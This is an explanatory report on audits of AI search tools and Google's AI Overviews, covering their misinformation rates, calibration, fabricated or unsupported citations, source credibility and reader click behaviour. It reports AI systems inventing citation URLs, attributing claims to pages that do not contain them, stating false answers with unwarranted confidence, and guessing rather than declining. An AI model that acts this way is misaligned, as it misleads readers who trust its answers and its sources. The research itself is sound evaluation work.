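According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Ordinary search results failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). NPR's standard for the search results was fairly generous, because a page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, even though a reader might have opened a different link.

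This is good evidence against the assumption that a list of links is safer, but the exact gap is less certain. One of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian and may account for many of the failures on Russian stories. With only 15 stories, a few awkward ones could also shift the totals considerably.

The summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the links below them. NPR collected 62 such summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the story, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links. Rare questions are a fair test of how an engine handles fresh propaganda, but they don't measure how often it misleads ordinary users.

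The chatbots may have done better than the summaries because they can spend longer on a question, search several times and compare sources, though NPR didn't test this. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves the answer. Summaries have less opportunity to recheck the evidence because they have to appear almost instantly for everyone.

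### Health and conspiracy theories

Wrong answers about health are the most likely to injure someone. *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice*, a Guardian investigation published in January 2026, examined searches about liver blood tests, among other searches. Google afterwards removed some of the overviews. The normal range for a test can depend on the patient's age and sex and on the laboratory, so a bare list of numbers could reassure someone who is ill. A benchmark like SimpleQA would miss this kind of failure, because every number might match a source.

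The Guardian's investigation is evidence that harmful answers existed and that Google considered some of them bad enough to withdraw. It can't show how common they were, because reporters look for failures and don't count the searches that went well. It also doesn't show that patients would have found better information in the links.

Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compared Google's AI overviews with its search links on two conspiracy theories. Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam describe the study in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026). One theory is that the trails behind aircraft, or "chemtrails", are part of a secret programme to alter the weather. The other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to monitor and control residents. The researchers wrote some queries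 in neutral language and others in the language of believers, and collected Google's first page of results for a week in January 2026.

Overviews for the believers' queries generally debunked the theories, though often with little more than a statement that they were misinformation. The results were worse for 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A search for "15 minute city segregation" also produced a notably different overview from a search for "15-minute cities". Google replied that overviews, like ordinary search, try to match web content to the words in the query.

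The ranked links also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Readers could at least see that these were videos and posts, whereas an overview that treats a conspiracy theory as a debate gives it some of Google's authority. The study covers only two theories, one week and one search engine, so the 12.5% shouldn't be applied to conspiracy theories in general.

The difference between the two theories is probably the more useful finding. Chemtrails have been around since the 1990s, and Google demoted bad results about them after researchers complained in 2015. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer, and fewer people have written careful rebuttals. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, summarised by Abu-Fadel, shows the same pattern. Models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only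 76% of those that none had. Suzgun and colleagues found that even a story only hours old can cause no trouble if the BBC has covered it well. The danger is greatest when the false version is online and nobody has published a good correction.

### Confidence and refusals

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a warning, ideally one that reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. An engine could be wrong fairly often and still be useful if readers could tell which answers to check.

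In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's models could judge their own accuracy by asking them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times, since a model should repeat an answer more often when it is more certain. For one model, o1-preview, how often it gave an answer roughly matched how likely that answer was to be right. This suggests that some models have useful information about their own uncertainty that readers don't see. The models were tested without search, however, and a search engine that reads a false page may become more certain of a false answer.

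Part of the explanation may be how developers score their models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p* points. An answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average, so the model should answer only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). If there is no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can never lower the score. OpenAI researchers whom the EBU and BBC cite argue that common methods of training and testing reward guessing in this way. If the penalty is 9 points, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 90%. With that penalty, the AI Overviews that Oumi tested would have averaged −0.5 points in October 2025 and +0.1 in February 2026.

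NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025 on false claims that were then circulating in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of their responses in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the chatbots gaining web search, which let them answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to sites set up to mislead.

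The share of the chatbots' actual answers that were false rose by less than the headline doubling, because in 2024 they answered only 69% of the questions. They gave false answers to 18% of all questions, which was about 26% of the questions they answered. If they had started answering everything at that rate, the total would have risen from 18% to 26%, so the end of refusals could account for about half of the increase to 35%. The rest may be because the questions they used to decline were harder, or because of the bad sources that NewsGuard blames. Users also got more good answers, as the share of responses that were neither false nor refusals rose from 51% to 65%, but the chatbots no longer told them to look elsewhere.

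Error rates vary widely between products. In 2025 Perplexity repeated false claims 47% of the time, while Gemini's rate had risen from 7% to 17%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Mistral's rate was 37% in both years, Euronews (2025) reported. NewsGuard chose the test claims because they were false and spreading, so all these rates are far higher than a user would see on ordinary questions.

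The broadcasters saw the same decline in refusals. The assistants refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first study, but only 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%, in the international study. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station on a mission planned for eight days. When two of the broadcasters asked Gemini why astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that this hadn't happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

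This confidence is a problem because many people trust it. Just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. A systematic review cited in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, suggested that health misinformation seems more credible when AI writes it than when people do.

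Caveats help only if readers reach them. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. It is simpler for Google and Bing to omit the summary and show only the links. Bing no longer writes summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. A chatbot has no list of links to show instead, so it may seem broken to users when it declines to answer, and its maker has a commercial reason to avoid that.

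### How an error spreads

Even if written answers and ranked links were wrong equally often, their errors would spread differently. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, one page in ten is wrong, and the readers are spread evenly among the pages. About 100 of them will read a page that is wrong. An answer engine that gets one question in ten wrong misleads the same number of people on average over many questions, but on any one question it may mislead all 1,000 or none.

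People who read a written answer are more likely to see the same error than people who read a list of results, but the difference isn't sharp. Readers of a list mostly choose the top few results, and an engine may word its answer differently from one minute to the next or get it right the second time. To the extent that people do see the same error, they lose a common way of finding out that they are wrong, which is to talk to someone who read something else. Two friends who ask the same engine may take their agreement as confirmation. However, a shared answer is easier to correct, since the company can change it for everyone at once, while a false page may stay online for years after others have refuted it.

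A wrong answer can also become a source. Someone may copy the mistake into an article or forum post without saying where it came from, and another engine may later retrieve that page and cite it. A reader who checks the citation will then find that the page supports the answer. If several people have copied the mistake, it may seem to have several independent sources.

Every step of this loop is plausible, and there is evidence for some of them. An audit of 1,500 American newspapers, cited by Suzgun and colleagues, found that about 9% of new articles were at least partly written by AI, and that the papers rarely disclosed it. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, chatbots repeated false stories from a network of 167 websites that used AI to produce Russian propaganda under names such as the "Boston Times".

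Neither finding measures how often answer engines' own errors return to them through the web. The 9% includes accurate articles and doesn't show whether the writers got their facts from an answer engine. The propagandists invented their stories on purpose, so their success shows that engines can retrieve AI-written falsehoods, but not that engines retrieve their own accidental errors. To measure that, researchers would have to record distinctive errors when they first appear in answers, watch for copies on the web, and then check whether engines start citing the copies. No published study seems to have done this, so claims that the web is filling up with recycled engine errors are still guesses about how many there are.

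Training can also spread corrections. Wack and his colleagues found signs that models gave better answers after training on fact-checks, though this part of their analysis was exploratory. If so, a single good article could correct the answer for many people who never read it, provided someone is still paid to write it.

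## Whether the cited sources exist and support the answer

A reader who doubts an answer can open the pages it cites, but the citations may be faulty. Some are made up, and others point to pages that don't support the claim. Links may also lead to a page that has gone offline, to the wrong article, or to a copy of the right one on another site. Some claims have no citation.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, suggests asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A link beside a sentence often shows only that the source exists. A hospital leaflet on adult doses, for example, could match an answer word for word and still be the wrong source for the parent of a sick baby.

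### Invented addresses and dead links

Search engines have long had dead links, because pages vanish after being indexed, but links to invented addresses are a mostly new problem. A conventional search engine normally lists a page because its crawler has found it. A language model that has seen thousands of newspaper addresses can make up another with the right domain and a plausible headline.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to separate dead links from fabricated addresses. It counted a failed address as a dead link if the archive had a copy and as fabricated if it didn't. Across ten models and research tools, 5% to 18% of addresses failed, and 3% to 13% appeared to be fabricated.

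Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in deep-research mode, in which a model searches repeatedly and writes a long report. It gave about 113 web addresses per question, and 13.3% of them seemed never to have existed. With OpenAI's deep-research tool, 10.1% of addresses failed, but about two-thirds of those had once been real pages. For four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, every failed address looked invented, but there were only 18 to 35 of these per model.

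Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds. That seems too confident, because the archive doesn't save everything, and a real page that disappeared without a copy would count as fabricated. Detection errors can be very large. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a 17% rate of phantom citations in survey papers about AI. After correcting how it extracted and classified references, the paper put the rate of fabricated ones at about 0.14%. Academic reference lists differ from search answers, but the correction is a reason to distrust any fabrication rate that nobody has checked by hand.

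A well-chosen source can also have a dead link. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, an official US report, at a government address that had gone offline months earlier. Across the ten models tested, the share of citations that led to unreachable pages ranged from 2.1% to 15.5%, and it was above 14% for both of Google's models.

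Broken web addresses are probably the easiest citation failure to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether an address works, and let them replace failed addresses before finishing an answer. The share of failed addresses fell below 1% for all three, and from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program doesn't check whether a working address leads to the right page.

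### Tracing a quotation to its article

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, is the best-known test of wrong citations. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, copied an excerpt from each of 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. The researchers gave every excerpt to eight tools (ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3) and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They then marked the article, publisher and web address in each of the 1,600 responses by hand.

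The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate (37%) and Grok 3 the highest (94%). ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited fabricated or broken URLs. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, sometimes after identifying the article correctly. The Tow Center did not separate invented URLs from dead ones, but most were presumably invented, since Google could still find the original articles.

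Other citations led to copies of the original articles. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of Texas Tribune articles in three of ten cases, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from USA Today, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. The original publisher loses the visit and often the credit, though a reader may lose nothing if the copy is faithful. Licensing deals didn't reliably lead to correct citations. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI, and gave no URL for that one.

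Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, which cost $20 and $40 a month, identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts. They also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined fewer questions. The paid versions could be worthwhile for someone who checks every link, but not for someone who pays to avoid checking.

The task is much narrower than ordinary search, since few people paste in a paragraph to find out where it came from. A tool could fail at this and still summarise the news well, so the 60% isn't an error rate for answers in general. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, and declining to answer would often have been the best response in those cases. The researchers ran each query only once.

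The comparison also favors ranked links, because the Tow Center chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The study shows that the tools of early 2025 often failed at something ordinary search could do, mostly without any sign of doubt, but not how often ordinary search would fail on excerpts chosen at random.

### Citation recall and precision

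Even when a citation leads to a real page, someone has to check whether the page supports the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang defined two measures of this support in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

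Suppose someone asks about an imaginary maritime museum and gets an answer of four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence in the answer | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1974. | Page A gives the year. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Its 3,000 model ships are the largest collection in the country. | Page A gives the number but makes no comparison. Page B is about another museum. | No | 0 of 2 |
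| It closes on Mondays, and a ticket costs £8. | Page C gives the closing day. Page D gives the price. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Children get in free. | The sentence has no citation. | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Pages C and D each cover only half of a sentence, but they count because together they cover all of it. Page A also covers half of the sentence about model ships, but that citation doesn't count because nothing supports the other half.

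Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. An engine could raise its recall by attaching dozens of pages to every sentence, but most of those citations would be useless, so its precision would fall sharply. It could get perfect precision by citing only one page, for its safest claim, but its recall would then be very low. Neither measure shows whether an answer is true, because a claim may still be true when the cited page doesn't support it.

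Liu and colleagues used these measures in the first audit of its kind, in February and March 2023. They sent 1,450 queries to each of four engines, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and 34 trained people judged the answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Perplexity had the highest recall, at 68.7%, and YouChat the lowest, at 11.1%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%. The standard for recall was strict, because every statement about the world needed a citation, including obvious ones such as that the Pope is Catholic.

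The engines with the most precise citations tended to give the answers people found least helpful. The correlation was −0.96, but four engines are weak evidence of a general rule. Liu and colleagues suspected that copying was the reason. When Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was useless. The audit is now mainly of historical interest. It left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither put citations in its answers at the time.

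### Claims in Google's overviews

Xu and colleagues checked individual factual claims rather than whole sentences. Their 55,393 queries produced 7,583 AI Overviews, which a language model split into claims, about 13 per overview. The model then compared each claim with the text available from all the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with one another.

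One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another sent readers to the ticket seller AXS for the Coachella festival, though none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

To validate the checker, two graduate students, one of them the paper's first author, independently labelled 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each of five categories. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the checker's in 98 cases. The checker overrated the support in the other two, and it did not wrongly flag any supported claim in the sample. This is reassuring, but 20 verdicts per category is a small sample, and a checker that got all 20 right could still be wrong more than 10% of the time. In the splitting step, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model missed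 273 facts, about one in six.

Two other problems probably make the 11.0% too high. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some cited pages also changed before the crawler read them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category were counted as supported, largely because weather forecasts had changed by then.

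Health claims were supported most often, at 94.8%, followed by political claims at 93.7%. This fits Google's policy of requiring stronger sources on sensitive subjects. However, the health figure comes from only 74 overviews, and an unsupported claim about a medicine can do harm even if such claims are rare.

At least one claim lacked support in 58% of the overviews. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, about 78% of overviews with 13 claims would contain at least one, so these claims must cluster to some extent. In 205 overviews (2.7%), fewer than half of the claims had support.

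### Chat models and deep research

Chat models did worse in the largest audit of 2026. Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming, and put each one to ten models with web search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They checked 761,495 citations against the linked pages. In 30.6% of cases, the page did not support the sentence that cited it, or the sentence seriously distorted the page.

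The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model, and GPT-5's was 42.3%. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, judged the citations and agreed well with three human annotators on samples of 200. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the distinct web addresses, and many of the rest were on forums that block automated visits. They used the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the figures may not match what people see in the apps.

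All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, so comparing their answers would not have revealed which citations failed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations passed. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed.

SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers by Kevin Wu and colleagues, is known for finding that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues give this figure as a share of statements, which would mean that most of what the models wrote lacked full support. Seo and colleagues give it as a share of responses, which is far more plausible, since one unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole response. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, even the models that retrieved pages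 gave valid links that did not fully support their answers.

More searching doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested deep-research tools and quicker search chats, and found that only 40% to 80% of the deep-research tools' citations were accurate. The sources listed by You.com's tool failed to support 74.6% of its statements, and those listed by Perplexity's failed to support 97.5%. Some products also listed many links they never cited in the text, which may matter because citations raise readers' trust.

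The 97.5% figure needs more checking before anyone relies on it. Venkit and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each source supported each statement, and its judgements correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 examples). The software also failed to read about 15% of the pages, which the researchers left out. Even with a large error in the judging, a great many statements would be unsupported.

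Models that spend longer reasoning may cite sources more reliably in some cases. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, 34.1% of citations from Perplexity's ordinary model failed, compared with 18.0% from its reasoning model, which cited about half as many pages. But the two xAI models differed by about two percentage points at most.

### The credibility of the cited sites

A page can fully support a sentence and still be a poor source, as the glue joke was. Xu and colleagues therefore also rated the cited sites from 0 to 1, using a score that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the links on the first page of results.

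That comparison favors the overviews because it includes about 32 links per results page, and half of them led to social media and other sites where users post freely. Few readers look at that many links. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews with only the first three links for the same query, the links scored slightly higher, at 0.753 against 0.736. The first link alone scored 0.777 against 0.740. The scores were almost equal over the first five links, and the overviews scored higher over the first ten. So an overview's sources are roughly as credible as the pages its readers would probably have opened.

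The 29.8% of cited domains that didn't appear on the first page of results were no worse in quality than the others. Citations to them scored 0.757 on average, compared with 0.724 for citations to domains that did appear, and far fewer led to social media. Their absence from the first page does make it harder to see why Google chose them.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached the opposite conclusion about credibility, finding that Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sources than ordinary results did. They ran 11,372 queries from existing research collections and other lists, in up to 243 countries, during 2024 and 2025. The credibility ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and covered only about a fifth of the domains. Aral and colleagues also merged its medium and low grades, so a site with a patchy record counted the same as one that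 promotes conspiracy theories.

The choice of ratings doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with factuality scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the overviews still scored higher than the first page of results. A measure based on how news sites link to one another showed no clear difference. The queries may matter more, since one team used current trending searches in the United States and the other used older questions around the world. Google also changed its models between the two studies. On present evidence, neither the overviews nor the ordinary results are clearly more credible.

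Chat products may draw on weaker sources for subjects where companies have products to sell. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* asked Copilot about 30 dietary supplements and six diseases. Of 3,081 links, 72.7% went to sources the study classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated medical sites. The classification was rough, however, because it counted manufacturers' own websites as verified.

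Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of a source and the fidelity with which it is cited are largely independent, but they give no figure. Seo and colleagues report results consistent with that conclusion. In their audit, 30.6% of citations misrepresented the page, 27.1% led to an unsuitable type of source for the subject, and 5.1% led to a page whose purpose clashed with the question, such as an advertisement cited for a plain fact. If these problems were unrelated, about 0.42% of citations would have all three, which is the share they found.

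Some models were good at choosing suitable sources or at representing them faithfully, but not both. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable sources, but the sources it cited often didn't contain what it attributed to them. Claude Haiku represented its sources much more faithfully, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. A citation to a reputable source is therefore little evidence that the source contains the claim.

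### Why the rates differ

The published failure rates run from 3% to 96%, largely because the audits count different things.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | An address that apparently never existed | 3% to 13% |
| Xu and colleagues | A claim that the overview's cited pages don't support | 11.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | A citation that doesn't support its sentence | 25.5% |
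| Seo and colleagues | A citation whose page the answer misrepresents | 30.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | A sentence without full support from its citations | 48.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | An overview with at least one unsupported claim | 58% |
| CJR | An excerpt that the tool traced incorrectly | Over 60% |
| Seo and colleagues | A response with at least one flawed citation of any kind | 71% to 96% |

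The most obvious difference in error rates comes from whether citations or responses are counted. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations misrepresented their source, but it gave nearly 13 per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such citation. Counting by response makes long answers look worse than short ones, even if their citations are just as reliable.

The rules for matching claims to pages also differ. Xu and colleagues passed a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it. Seo and colleagues checked only the page attached to the sentence, so a true claim with its citation in the wrong place would fail. But they ignored sentences without citations, which Liu and colleagues counted as failures.

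The questions also differed in difficulty. About half of the trending queries were about sports, where scores and schedules are easy to find. The Stack Exchange questions covered subjects that require expertise and where companies have something to sell. Google also showed no overview for 86% of the trending queries, whereas a chat model is expected to answer nearly everything. So the gap between 11.0% and 30.6% doesn't show that Google's overviews are three times as reliable as chat.

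The evidence that citations have become more reliable over time is mixed. In 2023, 27.3% of Perplexity's citations failed to support their sentences. In 2026, the rate was higher for one of its two models and lower for the other, though this comparison is rough because the questions and judges were different. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, accuracy improved, but correct answers were fully supported less often.

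## Whether readers open the sources

About one in nine claims in Google's overviews has no support on the cited pages, and readers can find this out only by opening those pages.

### A month of Google searches

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 adults in the United States. They belonged to a panel recruited to resemble the population and had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) counted 91,121 visits to Google results pages in these records.

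About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of their visits to results pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

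More than 1% of readers may check what an overview says, because someone who doubts it can also open one of the ordinary results below it. As many as 9% might have been checking, although many of them were surely just looking for a website. The 1% probably also undercounts clicks on citations. Pew collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, instead of saving them as people saw them. It then compared people's clicks with only the first three links in each overview.

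An overview's links change quickly. When Xu and colleagues repeated queries on different days in 2026, fewer than 1% of the pairs of overviews cited exactly the same pages, and on average the two sets shared only about 16% of their addresses. If the links on Pew's pages changed as much, the real click rate could have been a few times higher than 1%, which would still be low. Whether an overview appeared at all was much more stable, with the same outcome in 96% of pairs, so the delay affects the comparison between 8% and 15% less.

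Chapekis and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't show that overviews caused people to click less. Google decides which searches get an overview, and it favours long queries and questions. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound would often have left without clicking even if there were no overview, because a featured snippet would have answered the question, whereas someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website. Searches with and without overviews would therefore have had different click rates even if Google had never launched the feature.

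Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, and the difference in clicks remained. But two queries can have the same form even if one person wants a date and the other a long article, and no adjustment for wording can separate them. The link between overviews and ending a browsing session also calls for caution. In the adjusted results, questions were more likely than other queries to end a session even without an overview, and the link was weaker for questions than for other queries.

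### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who would see overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Each person installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 396 of them, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

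Google produced an overview for about 42% of queries, far more than in Pew's data from ten months earlier. The first three rows of the table cover only the queries that got an overview.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on adverts per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clicks to outside websites when Google had no overview to show | 0.63 | 0.66 |

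The last row is a check on the method. It covers searches where Google had no overview for the extension to hide, so the two groups should have behaved alike. The small difference between them was not statistically significant.

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%. PPC Land reported that a revision in June 2026 changed these figures to 39.8% and 34.5%. The increase in searches without a click is relative. Their share rose from 54% to 72%, so more than half of the searches would have ended without a click even if no overview had appeared. Across all searches, with or without an overview, people who saw overviews made about 19% fewer clicks to outside websites. In Pew's data, the share of visits with a click was almost 50% lower when an overview appeared. The equivalent fall here was about 39%, so differences between the queries may explain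 some of Pew's gap but probably not most of it.

Only about 8% of all clicks were on links in the overviews themselves, according to a later article by Agarwal and Sen. That is between 3 and 10 clicks per 100 searches with an overview, depending on which clicks they included in the total. It is more than Pew's 1%, as expected if Pew missed some, but readers still don't use these links to check most overviews.

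An overview's position on the page seems to have a large effect on how often people click. More than 80% of the overviews were at the top, and for those queries people who saw them made 0.32 clicks per search, compared with 0.60 for people who didn't. When the overview would have appeared lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). However, Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower for queries where people want to click. Overviews also reduced clicks more among people over 37 and among those who felt comfortable using AI tools.

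The experiment doesn't support Google's argument that extra searches make up for fewer clicks per search. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and those who didn't made about as many. But everyone in the study had probably been seeing overviews for well over a year. If people had already started asking Google more questions because of overviews, two weeks without them might not be long enough to break the habit, especially as over 95% of the participants in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

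The participants also rated Google about equally, at around 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, whether or not they saw overviews. This weakens companies' argument that written answers are more convenient. But rating Google as a whole after two weeks could miss small benefits, since a person could save ten seconds on each of 40 searches and still give the same score. Agarwal and Sen also didn't test whether people ended up with correct answers, which would be more informative than their satisfaction.

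Agarwal and Sen also tested Google's claim that the remaining clicks are better. They measured how long people stayed on the websites they opened and how often they quickly went back. They found no difference between the groups, which counts against the claim.

People sent to AI Mode clicked even less, at 0.36 clicks per search versus 0.52 for people using ordinary Google. They also rated the search experience much lower, at around 3 out of 5. Many left the study or installed other software to avoid AI Mode, and the people who stayed presumably minded it least. These results are weak evidence about people who choose AI Mode, because the extension imposed it on every search, including searches for a particular website.

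### Readers who already have their answer

A reader who wanted a film's release date and has read it has no reason to click. Search companies have long recognised this, and their researchers call it "good abandonment" because the person leaves the results page after getting what they came for.

In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to review search sessions, including screen recordings. The judges rated 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click as successful, and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click as failures. The researchers deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these percentages don't describe ordinary searching, where success without a click may be more common. Even so, a missing click alone doesn't show whether the search failed or the reader was content.

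The judges inferred success from behaviour. A reader who lingers over an answer and leaves without rephrasing the question looks successful, but a reader who believed a false answer would look much the same. Good abandonment is therefore a reasonable argument that written answers are convenient, but not that they are safe.

How often people click also depends on where they are searching. In the autumn of 2024 the Washington Post tested an AI search tool on its website with 37,561 readers. Some of them saw an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the ordinary search results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* that these readers opened a cited article after 14% of their searches. Clicks on the ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, so each search led to 18% fewer articles. But these readers searched 29% more often and read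 6% more articles each.

Readers can therefore get a written answer and still click many links. But the Post's readers had come to a newspaper to read articles, and every link led to another page on the same site. On Google, an extra search may only produce another overview, and Lee and colleagues warn that such services could gain searches without sending publishers more readers.

### Judging an answer without its source

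If readers rarely open the sources, they must rely on their own judgement to catch a wrong answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested that judgement with a shopping task in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. In the spring of 2023, 90 people in the United States each made five choices between two cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each choice had a correct answer. Some used an ordinary search engine with links, while others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in prose and gave no sources.

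The people with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those with links. On the first four choices they were just as accurate (95% against 92%, a difference that could easily be chance). They also enjoyed the work more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 against 3.1.

The researchers had chosen the fifth pair of cars because the model tended to get it wrong, confusing the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down. Of the people using the AI tool, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using links. Thirty of the 51 people with the tool asked a single question, and 23 of those 30 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Eleven people broke the problem into four or more smaller queries, received correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer questioned it, and people rated the AI tool as reliable as the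 search engine.

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a warning in a second experiment with 120 people. The tool marked measurements in red when the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult choice, accuracy was 26% with no marking, 53% with the red marking, and 58% when the tool also marked higher-probability figures in green. The marking worked largely because people noticed the red and asked again.

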